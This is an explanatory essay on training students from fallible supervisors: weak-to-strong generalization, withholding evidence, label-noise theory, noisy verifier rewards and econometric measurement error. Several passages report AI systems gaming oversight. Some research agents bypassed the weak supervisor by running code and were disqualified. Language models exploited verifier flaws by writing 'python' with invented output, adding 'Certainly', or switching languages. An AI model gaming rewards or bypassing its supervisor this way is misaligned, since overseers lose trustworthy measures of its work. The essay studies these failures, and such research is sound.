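# Withholding the Supervisor's Evidence from the Student, So That Its Errors Cannot Be Learned

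## Why students copy their supervisors' mistakes, and what withholding evidence is meant to do

In supervised learning, a model learns a task from examples labeled with answers. The labels may come from a paid annotator, a rule of thumb written as code, or another model, none of which is always right. Here, the supervisor is the source of the labels, and the student is the model that learns from them.

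Some of a supervisor's errors are random, and a student with plenty of data can average them away. Others are systematic, as when an annotator who favors confident prose repeatedly approves confident falsehoods, and a student can learn that bias as easily as it learns the task.

One proposed remedy changes the student's input and leaves the supervisor as it is. If that input omits whatever swayed the supervisor, and the student cannot infer it from the rest, then the supervisor's errors look like random noise to the student. The idea draws on the statistics of noisy labels and on co-training, a method that uses predictions from one view of a case as labels for another. Co-training's central theorem requires much the same condition.

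### A supervisor that sometimes goes by reputation

Suppose a supervisor judges whether news claims are true. In 60% of cases, it researches the claim and gets the answer right. In the other 40%, it does no research and answers "true" if the outlet has a good reputation and "false" if it has a bad one. Assume for simplicity that an outlet's reputation is equally likely to be good or bad, whether or not the claim is true. Half of the verdicts based on reputation are then right by luck, so the supervisor is right 80% of the time overall.

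Some symbols will help. Y is the true answer and S is the supervisor's label. W is the supervisor's evidence, which here means the finding of its research where it did any, and otherwise the outlet's reputation. V is the student's view, the part of each case that the student gets. The noise rate α is the chance that the supervisor labels a true claim false, and β is the chance that it labels a false claim true. For either mistake, the supervisor has to skip the research and the coin has to land the wrong way:

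α = β = 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2

Now suppose the student gets the complete file, with nothing withheld: the text of the claim, the outlet, and a note of whether the supervisor did any research and what it found. Training pushes the student towards whatever rule best predicts S. A student that always gave the true answer would match S on only 80% of claims. One that gave the research finding if there was one, and otherwise went by reputation, would match S on all of them. Training therefore favours the second rule, even though it gives the wrong answer on one claim in five. A weak student might never find that rule, and a small dataset might not single it out, but a capable student with enough data would probably learn it.

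The student can copy the supervisor's mistakes even without seeing the whole file. Suppose the student sees the text and the outlet, but not which claims the supervisor researched, and that a claim is only 30% likely to be true given its text. If the outlet is reputable, the chance that the supervisor called the claim true is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.58, so the student's best guess at the supervisor's label is "true", even though the claim is probably false. If the outlet is disreputable, the chance is 0.18. The outlet's reputation moves the student's estimate of the label by 40 percentage points, although in this example it carries no information about the truth.

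### Small models supervising large ones

The best-known experiments on capable students with fallible supervisors come from OpenAI. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied how people might supervise models more capable than themselves. They used a small language model to stand in for the human supervisor and a large one as the student.

First they fine-tuned the small model on correct answers, which made it a passable but error-prone supervisor, and had it label a fresh set of examples. They then fine-tuned the large model on those labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find its ceiling. Their measure of success is the "performance gap recovered":

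(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that does as well as if it had learned from correct answers scores 1.

GPT-4 with a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the gap on 22 language-classification datasets. Results on chess puzzles were mixed. On reward modelling, where the model predicts which of several chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. An extra term in the training objective reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they disagree with the label. Adding it raised the language result to nearly 80% for the widest gap between supervisor and student, but it did not help everywhere.

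So these students did not become identical to their supervisors, but they did copy some of their errors. A student that always gave the true answer would agree with an 80%-accurate supervisor 80% of the time. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which can only happen if the student shares some of the errors. The copying also grew during training. Where the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy against the truth often rose at first and then fell, well before the student had gone through the data once. Stopping each run at its best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the performance gap on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires the true answers, which the set-up assumes nobody has.

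With unlimited data, Burns and colleagues expect plain training on the supervisor's labels to end in perfect imitation and a score of zero. The research group EleutherAI, which repeated the experiment with open models, describes the tension in Bayesian terms. The labels are stronger evidence for the supervisor's heuristics than for the truth, but the student's pretraining gives it a higher prior on the truth. On this account, more data can hurt as well as help, because the evidence for the heuristics grows while the prior stays fixed. In EleutherAI's runs, with a Qwen model of half a billion parameters supervising a Llama model of eight billion, the student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement.

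However, one of the 2023 findings was that larger students agreed less with the supervisor's errors than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them and nobody stopped their training early. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the mistakes of smaller models, at least with limited data. They also caution against relying on this, because future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say after learning from so much human writing. That would make a human supervisor's errors easy to imitate, whereas the large models in these experiments had no pretraining in imitating small ones.

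### Which errors get through: the work up to 2026

Much of the later theory concerns which of a supervisor's errors reach the student. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study linear students under squared loss, where a student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In their smallest example, the supervisors in two worlds have the same average squared error of 5, but the student ends up with an error of 3 in one world and 6 in the other. The only difference is whether the supervisors' largest error lies in a direction the student can represent. Li and Cai also construct two worlds that look identical in unlabelled data, where a student that learns from a given supervisor does better than that supervisor in one world and worse in the other. Telling these worlds apart requires some correct answers or some knowledge of how the supervisors produced their labels.

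A shortage of data can also filter out a supervisor's errors. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) give student and supervisor the same linear model and training rule. The student can still outperform the supervisor if it gets enough supervisor-labelled examples to learn from, but not so many that it inherits the supervisor's noise. In a second model, extra labels help when the student's number of features is the scarcer resource. According to Zeinalpour and Najafi, Busbridge and colleagues (2025) found that adding teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminates the student's advantage in language models too.

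Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of the student's prior in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They tested hundreds of checkpoints from the pretraining of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo, and found that students beat their supervisors only when taken from later in pretraining. In their mathematical model, a pretrained student improves at first and then stalls at a level that depends on the supervisor's bias.

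Practical methods often try to keep bad labels away from the student. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to estimate from the supervisor's internal activations whether each label is right, and keep only the labels with the highest scores. In one test, a one-billion-parameter model supervised a thirteen-billion-parameter one on five question-answering benchmarks. The student averaged 73.8% before training, 74.7% after training on randomly chosen labels, 80.9% after training on the filtered ones, and 81.2% after training on correct labels. However, the filter must be trained on correct answers from a related dataset, and it becomes less accurate when the task format changes. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) avoids direct imitation, on the grounds that copying a weaker model limits how well the student can perform, and instead transfers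 the difference between a stronger and a weaker model.

Some recent methods come from automated research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, with a half-billion-parameter supervisor and a four-billion-parameter student. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap on judging chat replies. The agents recovered 0.97 within five days. When the researchers applied the best method to new tasks, it recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on code, according to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

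One reason to discount the 0.97 is that the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so the test set worked more like a validation set. On the mathematics and coding tasks, which the 0.97 does not cover, some agents bypassed the supervisor, for example by running code to see whether it was correct. Anthropic reports that the researchers caught and disqualified those entries. One of the stronger methods estimates how likely the supervisor is to err on each example and corrects the labels accordingly. Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and it gained half a point, which is within the noise.

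Average scores can also hide cases where a strong model is confidently wrong on exactly the examples in the weak model's blind spots. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) examines this failure in four training pipelines on two datasets of human preferences. A blind spot is a patterned error, so a filter or correction has to detect the pattern before it can address the error.

### Hiding what misled the supervisor

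In the experiments of Burns and colleagues, the student reads the same examples as its supervisor. Whatever feature of an example misled the supervisor is there for the student to learn from. The design with withheld evidence changes that, in three steps:

1. Split each case into two parts. In the news example, the outlet and the research findings go on one side, and the text of the claim goes on the other.
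2. Have the supervisor label the case from the first part.
3. Train the student on the second part, with the supervisor's labels as the answers.

The supervisor has to know what a claim says to research it. The design still works as long as the claim's wording doesn't sway the verdict.

The design relies on conditional independence given the truth. In the example, this means that someone who already knows whether a claim is true learns nothing more about the outlet's reputation or the supervisor's verdict from reading the claim's text. Text and verdict should still be related through the truth, or the student would have nothing to learn, but the condition rules out any other link between them. It fails if disreputable outlets have a recognisable prose style, or if the supervisor researches health claims and guesses at the rest, because the text then contains information about how the supervisor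 reached the verdict.

The text of the earlier claim makes it 30% likely to be true. A student who can't see the outlet has to average over both reputations, so the chance that the supervisor called the claim true is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.38. The student's best guess at the supervisor's label is now "false", which is also the best guess at the truth. The supervisor still makes the same mistakes on the same claims, but the student can't tell which claims those are. In Li and Cai's terms, the design builds the filter by hand, by ensuring that the student cannot represent the errors. The 2023 experiments offer some encouragement, since students learning from randomly flipped labels became substantially more accurate than the labels.

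Errors like these are "unlearnable" in the sense that no rule predicts them on new cases. In the example, every new claim has the same 20% chance of a wrong verdict, whatever its text. A large network may still memorize individual labels from its training set, including wrong ones, but this differs from learning how the supervisor errs. EleutherAI makes the same distinction, noting that the performance gap recovered is measured on a separate test set, so perfect imitation is not the same as overfitting to single data points.

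Memorizing can still do harm, however. A crude student might give each new claim the label of the most similar claim it has stored. Even if similar claims always share the same true answer, this student would get about one new claim in five wrong, because one stored label in five is wrong. Its mistakes would be unrelated to the new claim's outlet, and a student that averaged over many similar claims would avoid most of them. The protection is weaker when the student is used to correct the labels it trained on, because it can repeat the errors it memorized for those claims.

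## Errors that depend only on the true answer, and what a student learns from them

Once the student in the news example can no longer see the outlet, every claim it reads has the same 20% chance of a wrong verdict. Statisticians call such errors class-conditional noise, because the chance of a wrong label depends only on the case's true class. If the chance also varies with features of the case, the noise is instance-dependent.

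A withheld view produces class-conditional noise when it is independent of the supervisor's label given the truth. Suppose for now that this condition holds, and that the student trains on the labels as if they were all correct (noise-blind training). One line of algebra then shows what the student learns.

### The student's score

Write η(v) for the clean probability, the chance that the true answer is positive given the student's view v. A flexible student with plenty of data learns P(S = 1 | v), the chance that the supervisor gives a positive label to a case that looks like v. Call this the student's score. A positive label can come from a positive case that the supervisor got right or from a negative case that it got wrong, so

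P(S = 1 | v) = (1 − α)η(v) + β(1 − η(v)) = β + (1 − α − β)η(v)

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) derives the same formula for the more general case where α and β vary with v. For the claim that was 30% likely to be true, the formula gives 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38, as before.

The score is a straight line in η. It runs from β, where the view rules out a positive answer, to 1 − α, where the view guarantees one. For any two views v and v′, the scores differ by

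(1 − α − β) × (η(v) − η(v′))

If α + β is below 1, the factor in front is positive, and the student ranks cases in the same order as the clean probability. If α + β equals 1, every case gets the same score, so the student learns nothing about the true answer. If α + β is above 1, the order reverses, and the student ranks the most likely cases last.

The labels alone can't be used to tell whether α + β is below or above 1. A supervisor with α = β = 0.2 labels a claim "true" 38% of the time when the claim is 30% likely to be true. A supervisor with α = β = 0.8 does the same when the claim is 70% likely to be true, since 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.38. Knowing that the supervisor is better than chance therefore requires another source of information.

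"Better than chance" here means that the supervisor is more likely to give a positive label to a positive case than to a negative one, which is different from being right most of the time. If 90% of claims are true, a supervisor that always answers "true" is 90% accurate, but α is 0 and β is 1, so the student learns nothing. On the same claims, a supervisor that answers "true" to 40% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones is right only 45% of the time, but its labels still teach the correct ranking.

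### The ranking survives, but the cut-off moves

Suppose α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, so that the supervisor misses positives more often than it invents them. The score is then 0.1 + 0.6η:

| Clean probability η | Student's score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.46 |
| 0.667 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.70 |

The scores always increase with η, so they preserve the ranking of cases, but they are not calibrated. A case that is 80% likely to be positive gets a score of 0.58, and the score matches the clean probability only at η = 0.25.

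A student that answers "positive" only when its score is above 0.5 will answer "negative" for every case with η between 0.5 and 0.667, although each of those cases is more likely positive than negative. At η = 0.6, it is wrong 60% of the time, while the best possible answer, "positive", would be wrong 40% of the time.

This damage is confined to ambiguous cases. When the student's view settles the answer, the score is 0.1 or 0.7, and the 0.5 cut-off gives the right result. But withholding evidence will probably make more cases ambiguous to the student, which can increase the number where the cut-off fails.

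Anyone who knows α and β can correct the scores by computing η = (score − β) / (1 − α − β) or by moving the cut-off to 0.4. The rates could be estimated from a small sample of cases with verified answers. They could also be read from the scores themselves if some views make one answer certain and others make the opposite answer certain, because the lowest score is then β and the highest is 1 − α.

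With equal flip rates, as in the news example, the 0.5 cut-off stays where it was, but other cut-offs move. An editor who wants only claims that are at least 90% likely to be true would need to set her cut-off at 0.74. If she set it at 0.9, she would publish nothing, because no claim can score above 0.8.

### Measuring the ranking, and paying for it in data

The usual measure of a ranking is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1 and a random one has 0.5.

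Without true answers, one can only compute the AUC against the supervisor's labels. Let a be the share of the supervisor's positives that are really negative, and b the share of its negatives that are really positive. Under class-conditional noise, mislabelled cases look to the student like ordinary members of their true class. A comparison between a labelled positive and a labelled negative is therefore sometimes the right way round, sometimes a comparison within one class (which comes out even on average) and sometimes backwards. Adding these up gives

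noisy AUC − ½ = (1 − a − b) × (clean AUC − ½)

With α = 0.3, β = 0.1 and equal numbers of positive and negative cases, a is 0.125 and b is 0.25, so the factor is 0.625. A student with a clean AUC of 0.9 gets 0.75 when measured against the supervisor, and even a perfect student gets only about 0.81. But the better of two students on the supervisor's labels is also the better one on the truth. Menon and colleagues trace this equivalence, which Menon and others proved in 2015, to the way class-conditional noise shrinks every difference in η by the same factor. (The same shrinking reappears in the theory of measurement error, where it applies to the slope of a regression line.)

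Smaller differences take more data to detect. If two kinds of claim differ by 10 percentage points in η, their scores differ by 6 points when 1 − α − β is 0.6. The sampling error of an estimated proportion falls with the square root of the number of examples, so the student needs about 1/(1 − α − β)² times as many labels to detect the same difference in η. That is 2.8 times as many at 0.6, 25 times at 0.2, and 100 times at 0.1.

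Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues find the same scaling in the worst-case bounds of *Label Noise* (2024). They define a "relative signal strength" for each case. With two possible answers, it is the distance of the noisy score from 0.5 divided by the distance of η from 0.5, or zero if the two lie on opposite sides of 0.5. The part of the error that more data can remove is proportional to (1/κ)√(1/n), where n is the number of labels and κ is a minimum signal strength. When the two flip rates are equal, the signal strength is 1 − α − β for every case.

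All of this assumes the student can learn the score accurately. Menon and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Long and Servedio, in which linear models trained with a common family of objectives did about as well as random guessing when labels were flipped purely at random and at equal rates. So random errors are harmless in the limit for a sufficiently flexible student but may harm a rigid one.

### When some cases are harder to label than others

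Now suppose the supervisor researches every health claim but only one political claim in five, and goes by reputation for the rest. If the student can tell health from politics, the noise is instance-dependent. Both flip rates are 0 for health claims and 0.4 for political ones. A political claim that is 90% likely to be true gets a score of 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58, while a health claim that is 60% likely to be true gets 0.60, so the student ranks the health claim higher even though it is less likely to be true.

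The student still answers "true" to both, and both answers are the best available. Menon and colleagues prove that this holds generally if, for each case, the two flip rates are equal and below one half. They also bound the accuracy lost through imperfect training. If the worst flip rate is 0.4, a student that falls one percentage point short of the best possible agreement with the supervisor falls at most five points short of the best possible accuracy. So a cut-off of 0.5 still works when the two flip rates are equal but vary from case to case, although the ranking can be wrong. Constant but unequal rates preserve the ranking but make that cut-off wrong.

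Menon and colleagues also give conditions under which the ranking survives noise that varies from case to case:

- α + β stays below 1 for every case.
- The flip rates depend on the case only through a score that orders cases as η does.
- Both flip rates are highest where η is near one half and fall off towards either end.
- The difference α − β never increases as cases become more likely to be positive.

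This is roughly how a careful human annotator might err, with most mistakes on cases that are hard for anybody. Menon and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten sixes and sevens that a linear rule could separate perfectly, flipping labels mostly near the boundary between the two digits. With 30% of the labels flipped, ordinary linear regression still classified 94% of new images correctly. With 45% flipped, its accuracy fell to 69%, while the Isotron, an algorithm that learns a direction and a rising curve together without knowing the flip rates, reached 81%.

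In Menon and colleagues' guarantee for the ranking, "hard" has to mean hard given the student's view. A weak supervisor, such as a small model or a hurried person, will often be wrong about cases that a capable student finds easy, where η is close to 0 or 1. The guarantee does not cover that pattern of errors.

According to Zhu and colleagues, a cleverer training method could recover very little in the worst case. Let ε be the share of cases whose signal strength is no higher than κ. With two possible answers, no method that learns only from the noisy labels can guarantee an excess error below about ε/2 plus a term that shrinks with more data. Noise-blind training guarantees ε plus a similar term, so it is close to optimal only in the sense that no other method does much better. It still gives the wrong answer, however much data it gets, in cases where the best guess at the supervisor's label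 differs from the best guess at the truth.

The bound applies to a learner that knows nothing more about the noise. In the example with α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the band between 0.5 and 0.667 has zero signal strength and counts towards ε, but anyone who knows the two rates can correct the errors there by moving the cut-off. Zhu and colleagues also show that only one kind of noise preserves the best answer whatever the clean probabilities are. For each case, the noise must spread the wrong labels evenly over the wrong answers and leave the right answer as the likeliest label. With two answers, this requires equal flip rates below one half, while with ten, the share of wrong labels can be anything below 90%.

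Real networks can also memorize wrong labels. Zhu and colleagues found that a large image classifier trained end to end on noisy labels got steadily worse as the noise increased. They had more success when they froze a network that had learned its features without any of the noisy labels and trained only a linear classifier on top. On a set of photographs that human annotators had mislabelled 40% of the time, this reached 95.7% accuracy, slightly behind the best specialised method at 96.3%. On a harder set with 100 categories, it reached 83.2%, against 73.8% for the best earlier entry.

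Zhu and colleagues estimate that in the set of photographs with 40% wrong labels, the human errors changed the best answer for no more than about 4% of images. This is a conjecture based on fitted models, but it suggests that a high error rate can leave most of the signal intact. However, these annotators were labeling small photographs, and sometimes mistaking a cat for a dog may be less harmful than a shared prejudice about news outlets.

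### Equal accuracy, different errors

Burns and colleagues tested how much the structure of errors matters when accuracy stays the same. For each dataset they prepared six sets of labels with identical error rates. One set came from the weak model itself. For the other five, they started from the correct answers and flipped just enough of them to match:

- labels chosen at random;
- the labels of the longest prompts;
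- the labels of the shortest prompts;
- the cases on which the strong model, trained on correct answers, was least confident;
- the cases on which that model was most confidently right.

Students trained on labels with random flips often kept improving throughout training and did not learn the errors. Students trained on the weak model's own labels often avoided the errors at first and then learned them, as in the main experiments. Students learned the errors on the longest prompts much faster, as one might expect, since a student can easily tell a long prompt from a short one.

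In a smaller experiment, Burns and colleagues combined systematic and random errors. The supervisor was a linear classifier that used only some of the student's features, so the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly. The researchers also flipped some of the supervisor's labels at random. The student averaged away the random errors but kept the systematic ones, so it recovered only to about the accuracy the supervisor had before the flips.

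They also tried the reverse of withholding evidence. They added a sentence to every prompt stating whether the supervisor thought the answer was correct, so the student could copy the label straight from its input. The average share of the performance gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the extra confidence term in the objective.

Burns and colleagues caution that random noise is an easy error structure and quite unlike the errors people make. This is a fair warning against reading too much into the random-flip results, although withholding a view from the student is meant to produce this easy structure.

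### Noisy rewards for language models

Since 2025, much of the research on this question has moved to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a standard way of training language models to reason. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program or another model (the verifier) marks each one right or wrong, and training makes answers like those marked right more likely. The verifier is the supervisor here, α is the rate at which it rejects right answers, and β is the rate at which it accepts wrong ones.

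Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the factor 1 − α − β governs this kind of training too. They call it J, after the statistician Youden's index. If p is the probability that the model answers a problem wrongly, their simplified model of training gives

dp/dt = −c × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where c is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When J is positive, wrong answers die out. When it is zero, nothing systematic happens, and when it is negative, wrong answers take over. Random errors with a positive J thus change how fast the model learns without changing where it ends up. The slowdown can be substantial: with a perfect verifier p eventually shrinks as 1/t², but if the verifier ever rejects right answers it shrinks only as 1/t. The model also has to produce a right answer occasionally, or there is nothing to reinforce.

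Real training runs stop after a fixed time, so a slowdown can look like a permanent loss. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that the coding model of Rad and colleagues scored 20.8 with clean rewards. At J = 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most of the errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6 when most were wrongful acceptances. In another of the surveyed studies, a Qwen model reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% with no flips. A Llama model collapsed at 30%, where J is still 0.4, so the simple theory is incomplete.

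The most direct comparison of random and systematic errors comes from Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two models on sums with several decimal numbers, for which a perfect verifier is easy to write, and then planted errors in the verifier. Their definition of a random error is the familiar one: given whether the answer is right, the error is independent of the question and of what the model wrote. This is the percentage of new sums that each model got right after training:

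| Verifier's error | Qwen, 1.7 billion parameters | OLMo, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that contain a certain formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
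| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly lowered scores by a few points, although OLMo's score fell by more than 13 when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. Systematic rejections did little harm in these experiments because the models learned to avoid them. When Egashira and colleagues made the verifier reject anything in English, Qwen switched to Chinese.

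Systematic acceptances were much worse. The model rewarded for "python" began writing Python-like code and inventing its output, and it lost the ability to add. The model rewarded for "Certainly" mostly put the word before valid reasoning, so its performance stopped improving but did not collapse. The initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly, because a trigger that the model rarely uses at first produces few errors until the model learns to use it. When the "python" rule applied only half the time, the model did not exploit it, and training went almost as well as with a perfect verifier.

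These are planted errors on a single arithmetic task. Natural errors seem to lie between the extremes. *Checking the Checkers* cites a verifier that rejected 49% of right answers on the hardest quarter of problems and under 1% on the easiest quarter. Its β rose from 0.32 to 0.83 as the models it judged became stronger, so neither rate was close to constant. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), which audits mathematics verifiers, also treats wrongful rejections as systematic. By contrast, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines ordinary software tests that let some faulty programs through, and finds that training did not amplify the errors. But in one run, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks identifiable in advance.

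Gupta and Joshi argue that the type of error explains most of the apparent contradictions in this literature. Studies that found noisy rewards tolerable had flipped them at random, whereas a study that found them destructive had used wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes. Those wrong answers lowered performance by 1.5 to 9.8 points, depending on how many there were. Methods that correct for known values of α and β gained up to 6.7 points elsewhere, but they failed on those labels even when the experimenters supplied the true rates. That fits the algebra above, because the corrections assume that the rates are the same for every case.

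Egashira and colleagues did not tell the models in their experiments what the verifier checked for. The models found the word "python" by trial and error, because the verifier's evidence included their own answers. Keeping the supervisor's rule secret is therefore no protection if the student can see or produce the feature that triggers the error.

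## Classical and non-classical measurement error

Economists dealt with faulty labels long before anyone trained a language model on them, because survey respondents forget, misunderstand and sometimes hide things. In some surveys, more than half of the people who receive a welfare benefit fail to report it (Meyer and Mittag, 2014, *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models*). An economist studying which households use the benefit may have only these answers. Econometrics therefore has a well-developed theory of which errors bias a regression's estimates and which only make them less precise.

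A linear regression estimates how the average outcome changes with a predictor. If the outcome is coded 1 for yes and 0 for no, a slope of 0.10 means that the chance of a yes is 10 percentage points higher for each additional unit of the predictor.

### Errors that only add noise

Write the label as the truth plus an error, S = Y + U. For now, Y can be any number, such as the quality of an essay. Since averages add up, regressing the label on a predictor X gives

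slope of S on X = slope of Y on X + slope of U on X

The last term is the entire bias. Bound, Brown and Mathiowetz (2001), in *Measurement error in survey data*, define "classical" error as error that is unrelated to the true value, to the other variables in the model and to any errors in measuring those variables. Classical error in the outcome has no slope on X, so the estimated slope is right on average but less precise. If the error has the same variance as the part of Y that X leaves unexplained, the standard error of the slope grows by about 41%, which doubling the sample offsets.

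Error in a predictor does more damage, even when it is classical. Suppose an economist regresses wages on reported years of schooling, and some reports are off by a year or two at random. Part of the variation in the reports is then noise that has no effect on wages, so a year of schooling appears to matter less than it does. The slope shrinks by the factor

variance of true X / (variance of true X + variance of the error)

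which is 0.8 if the error has a quarter of the variance of the truth. Hausman (2001), in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, calls this the "Iron Law of Econometrics", since estimates usually come out smaller than expected. He cites a review by David Card, in which estimates of the return to schooling were often 25% to 33% too low.

### Why a yes/no label cannot have classical error

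With a yes/no label, the error U is either 0 or −1 when the true answer is 1, so it averages −α. When the true answer is 0, U is either 0 or 1, so it averages β. If the error were unrelated to the truth, these averages would be equal, but −α equals β only when both are zero. Any yes/no label that is sometimes wrong therefore has what Meyer and Mittag call "necessarily non-classical" error. Asking the supervisor for a probability instead doesn't help, because a probability can't be too high when the truth is 1 or too low when it is 0.

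If the errors depend only on the truth, the resulting bias is simple. The average error is β − (α + β)Y, so its slope on any predictor is −(α + β) times the true slope. Adding the two slopes gives

slope of S on X = (1 − α − β) × slope of Y on X

Suppose each extra source that an article cites raises the chance that its main claim is true by 10 percentage points. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the error has a slope of −0.03, so the slope in the labels is 0.07 instead of 0.10. Every other slope shrinks by the same factor, so their signs and relative sizes stay the same, as the ranking of cases did.

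Numerical scores can have non-classical error too. Bound and colleagues often find that survey errors are negatively correlated with true values. A grader who avoids both ends of the scale makes errors of this kind, overrating weak essays and underrating strong ones. Anything that predicts quality will then seem to matter less than it does.

A less flexible model can add further bias. Economists often fit yes/no outcomes with a probit or logit model, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. As with the student's scores, mislabelling keeps the share of positive labels between β and 1 − α, so the curve has the wrong shape for the data. Hausman reports simulations from Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton (1998), *Misclassification of the dependent variable in a discrete-response setting*, in which as little as 2% mislabelling caused significant bias even in large samples. Their remedy is to let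 the curve run from β to 1 − α and to estimate both rates along with the slopes. On survey data about who had changed jobs, the method estimated β at 6% and α at 31%. It doesn't require checking any answers, but it assumes that α + β is below 1 and that the two rates are the same for everybody.

### When the error follows a predictor

Now suppose a supervisor judges whether answers to exam questions are right, and passes long answers 10 points more often than short ones, whether or not they are right. Length has no bearing on the truth in this example:

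| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share that are right | 50% | 50% |
| Right answers that pass | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong answers that pass | 10% | 20% |
| All answers that pass | 45% | 55% |
| Verdicts that are correct | 85% | 85% |

The supervisor is too strict with short answers and too lenient with long ones, so the labels show a slope of 0.10 on length when the true slope is zero. A check of the supervisor's accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the supervisor is equally accurate on short and long answers.

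The invented slope can also reverse a real one. If long answers were right 45% of the time and short ones 55%, the true slope would be −0.10. The labels would shrink that to −0.07 and then add 0.10, so long answers would pass 3 percentage points more often than short ones despite being wrong more often. No single scaling factor can correct this, because the slope in the labels is the sum of a shrunken true slope and one the supervisor added.

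If the student can't tell how long an answer is, the table's two columns merge, α and β both become 0.15, and the errors depend only on the truth. But hiding the length isn't enough if another feature is correlated with it. Suppose 80% of long answers have headings and 30% of short ones do. A student that is given the headings but not the length still learns a slope of about 0.05 on headings, half the original bias, even though headings are also unrelated to the truth. Economists call this omitted-variable bias.

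### Food stamps in two surveys

Meyer and Mittag compared random errors with real ones using data on food stamps, an American welfare programme. They linked two national surveys to administrative records from Illinois and Maryland, which they treated as the truth, and kept households with incomes below twice the poverty line. They then regressed receipt of food stamps on income, whether the head of the household was 50 or older, and whether the household lived in Maryland.

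In the American Community Survey, 26% of food stamp recipients did not report receiving them, and 2% of non-recipients reported that they did. In the Current Population Survey, the rates were 39% and 3%. To see the effect of random errors, Meyer and Mittag randomly flipped the administrative records at these rates, repeating the process 500 times. The table gives the bias in each slope as a percentage of the slope in the records. A minus sign means the estimate was too close to zero.

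| Survey and predictor | Random errors | Actual survey errors |
|---|---|---|
| American Community Survey: income | −28% | +6% |
| American Community Survey: aged 50 or older | −29% | −10% |
| Current Population Survey: income | −42% | −9% |
| Current Population Survey: aged 50 or older | −42% | −22% |
| Current Population Survey: Maryland | −43% | −25% |

(The Maryland slope in the American Community Survey was too imprecise to be useful.)

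As the algebra predicts, the random errors shrank the slopes by about 28% in one survey and 42% in the other. The actual errors distorted the slopes less, but only because two biases partly cancelled. Random misreporting would have pulled the slopes towards zero, while the link between misreporting and the predictors pushed them away from it. With a different pattern of misreporting, both biases could have pushed the slopes in the same direction.

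Because of this cancellation, the obvious correction can make the bias worse. An economist who assumed random errors would divide each survey slope by 1 − α − β. That would take the income slope from 6% too steep to about 47% too steep in the American Community Survey, and from 9% too shallow to about 58% too steep in the Current Population Survey. In the journal version, *Misclassification in binary choice models* (2017), Meyer and Mittag report that wrongly restricting how errors relate to the predictors made the bias worse in every estimator they examined.

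### Language models as annotators

Social scientists now often have a language model label their documents and then use the labels as the outcome in a regression. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, show that even highly accurate labels can bias the regression. In one of their simulations, the labels were 90% accurate, but the regression's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. Collecting more documents wouldn't help, because the intervals would narrow around the wrong value.

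Labelling errors can badly bias even a simple average. When a language model labelled 500 texts as misinformation or not, it was right on 77.6% of them, but the share of misinformation estimated from its labels was off by 9 percentage points. Confidence intervals based on those labels contained the true share in fewer than 1% of trials. The bias depends on the balance between the two kinds of error as well as on the total number of errors. If half of the texts are misinformation, labellers with α = β = 0.2 and with α = 0.4 and β = 0 are both 80% accurate, but the first gets the share exactly right and the second puts it at 30%.

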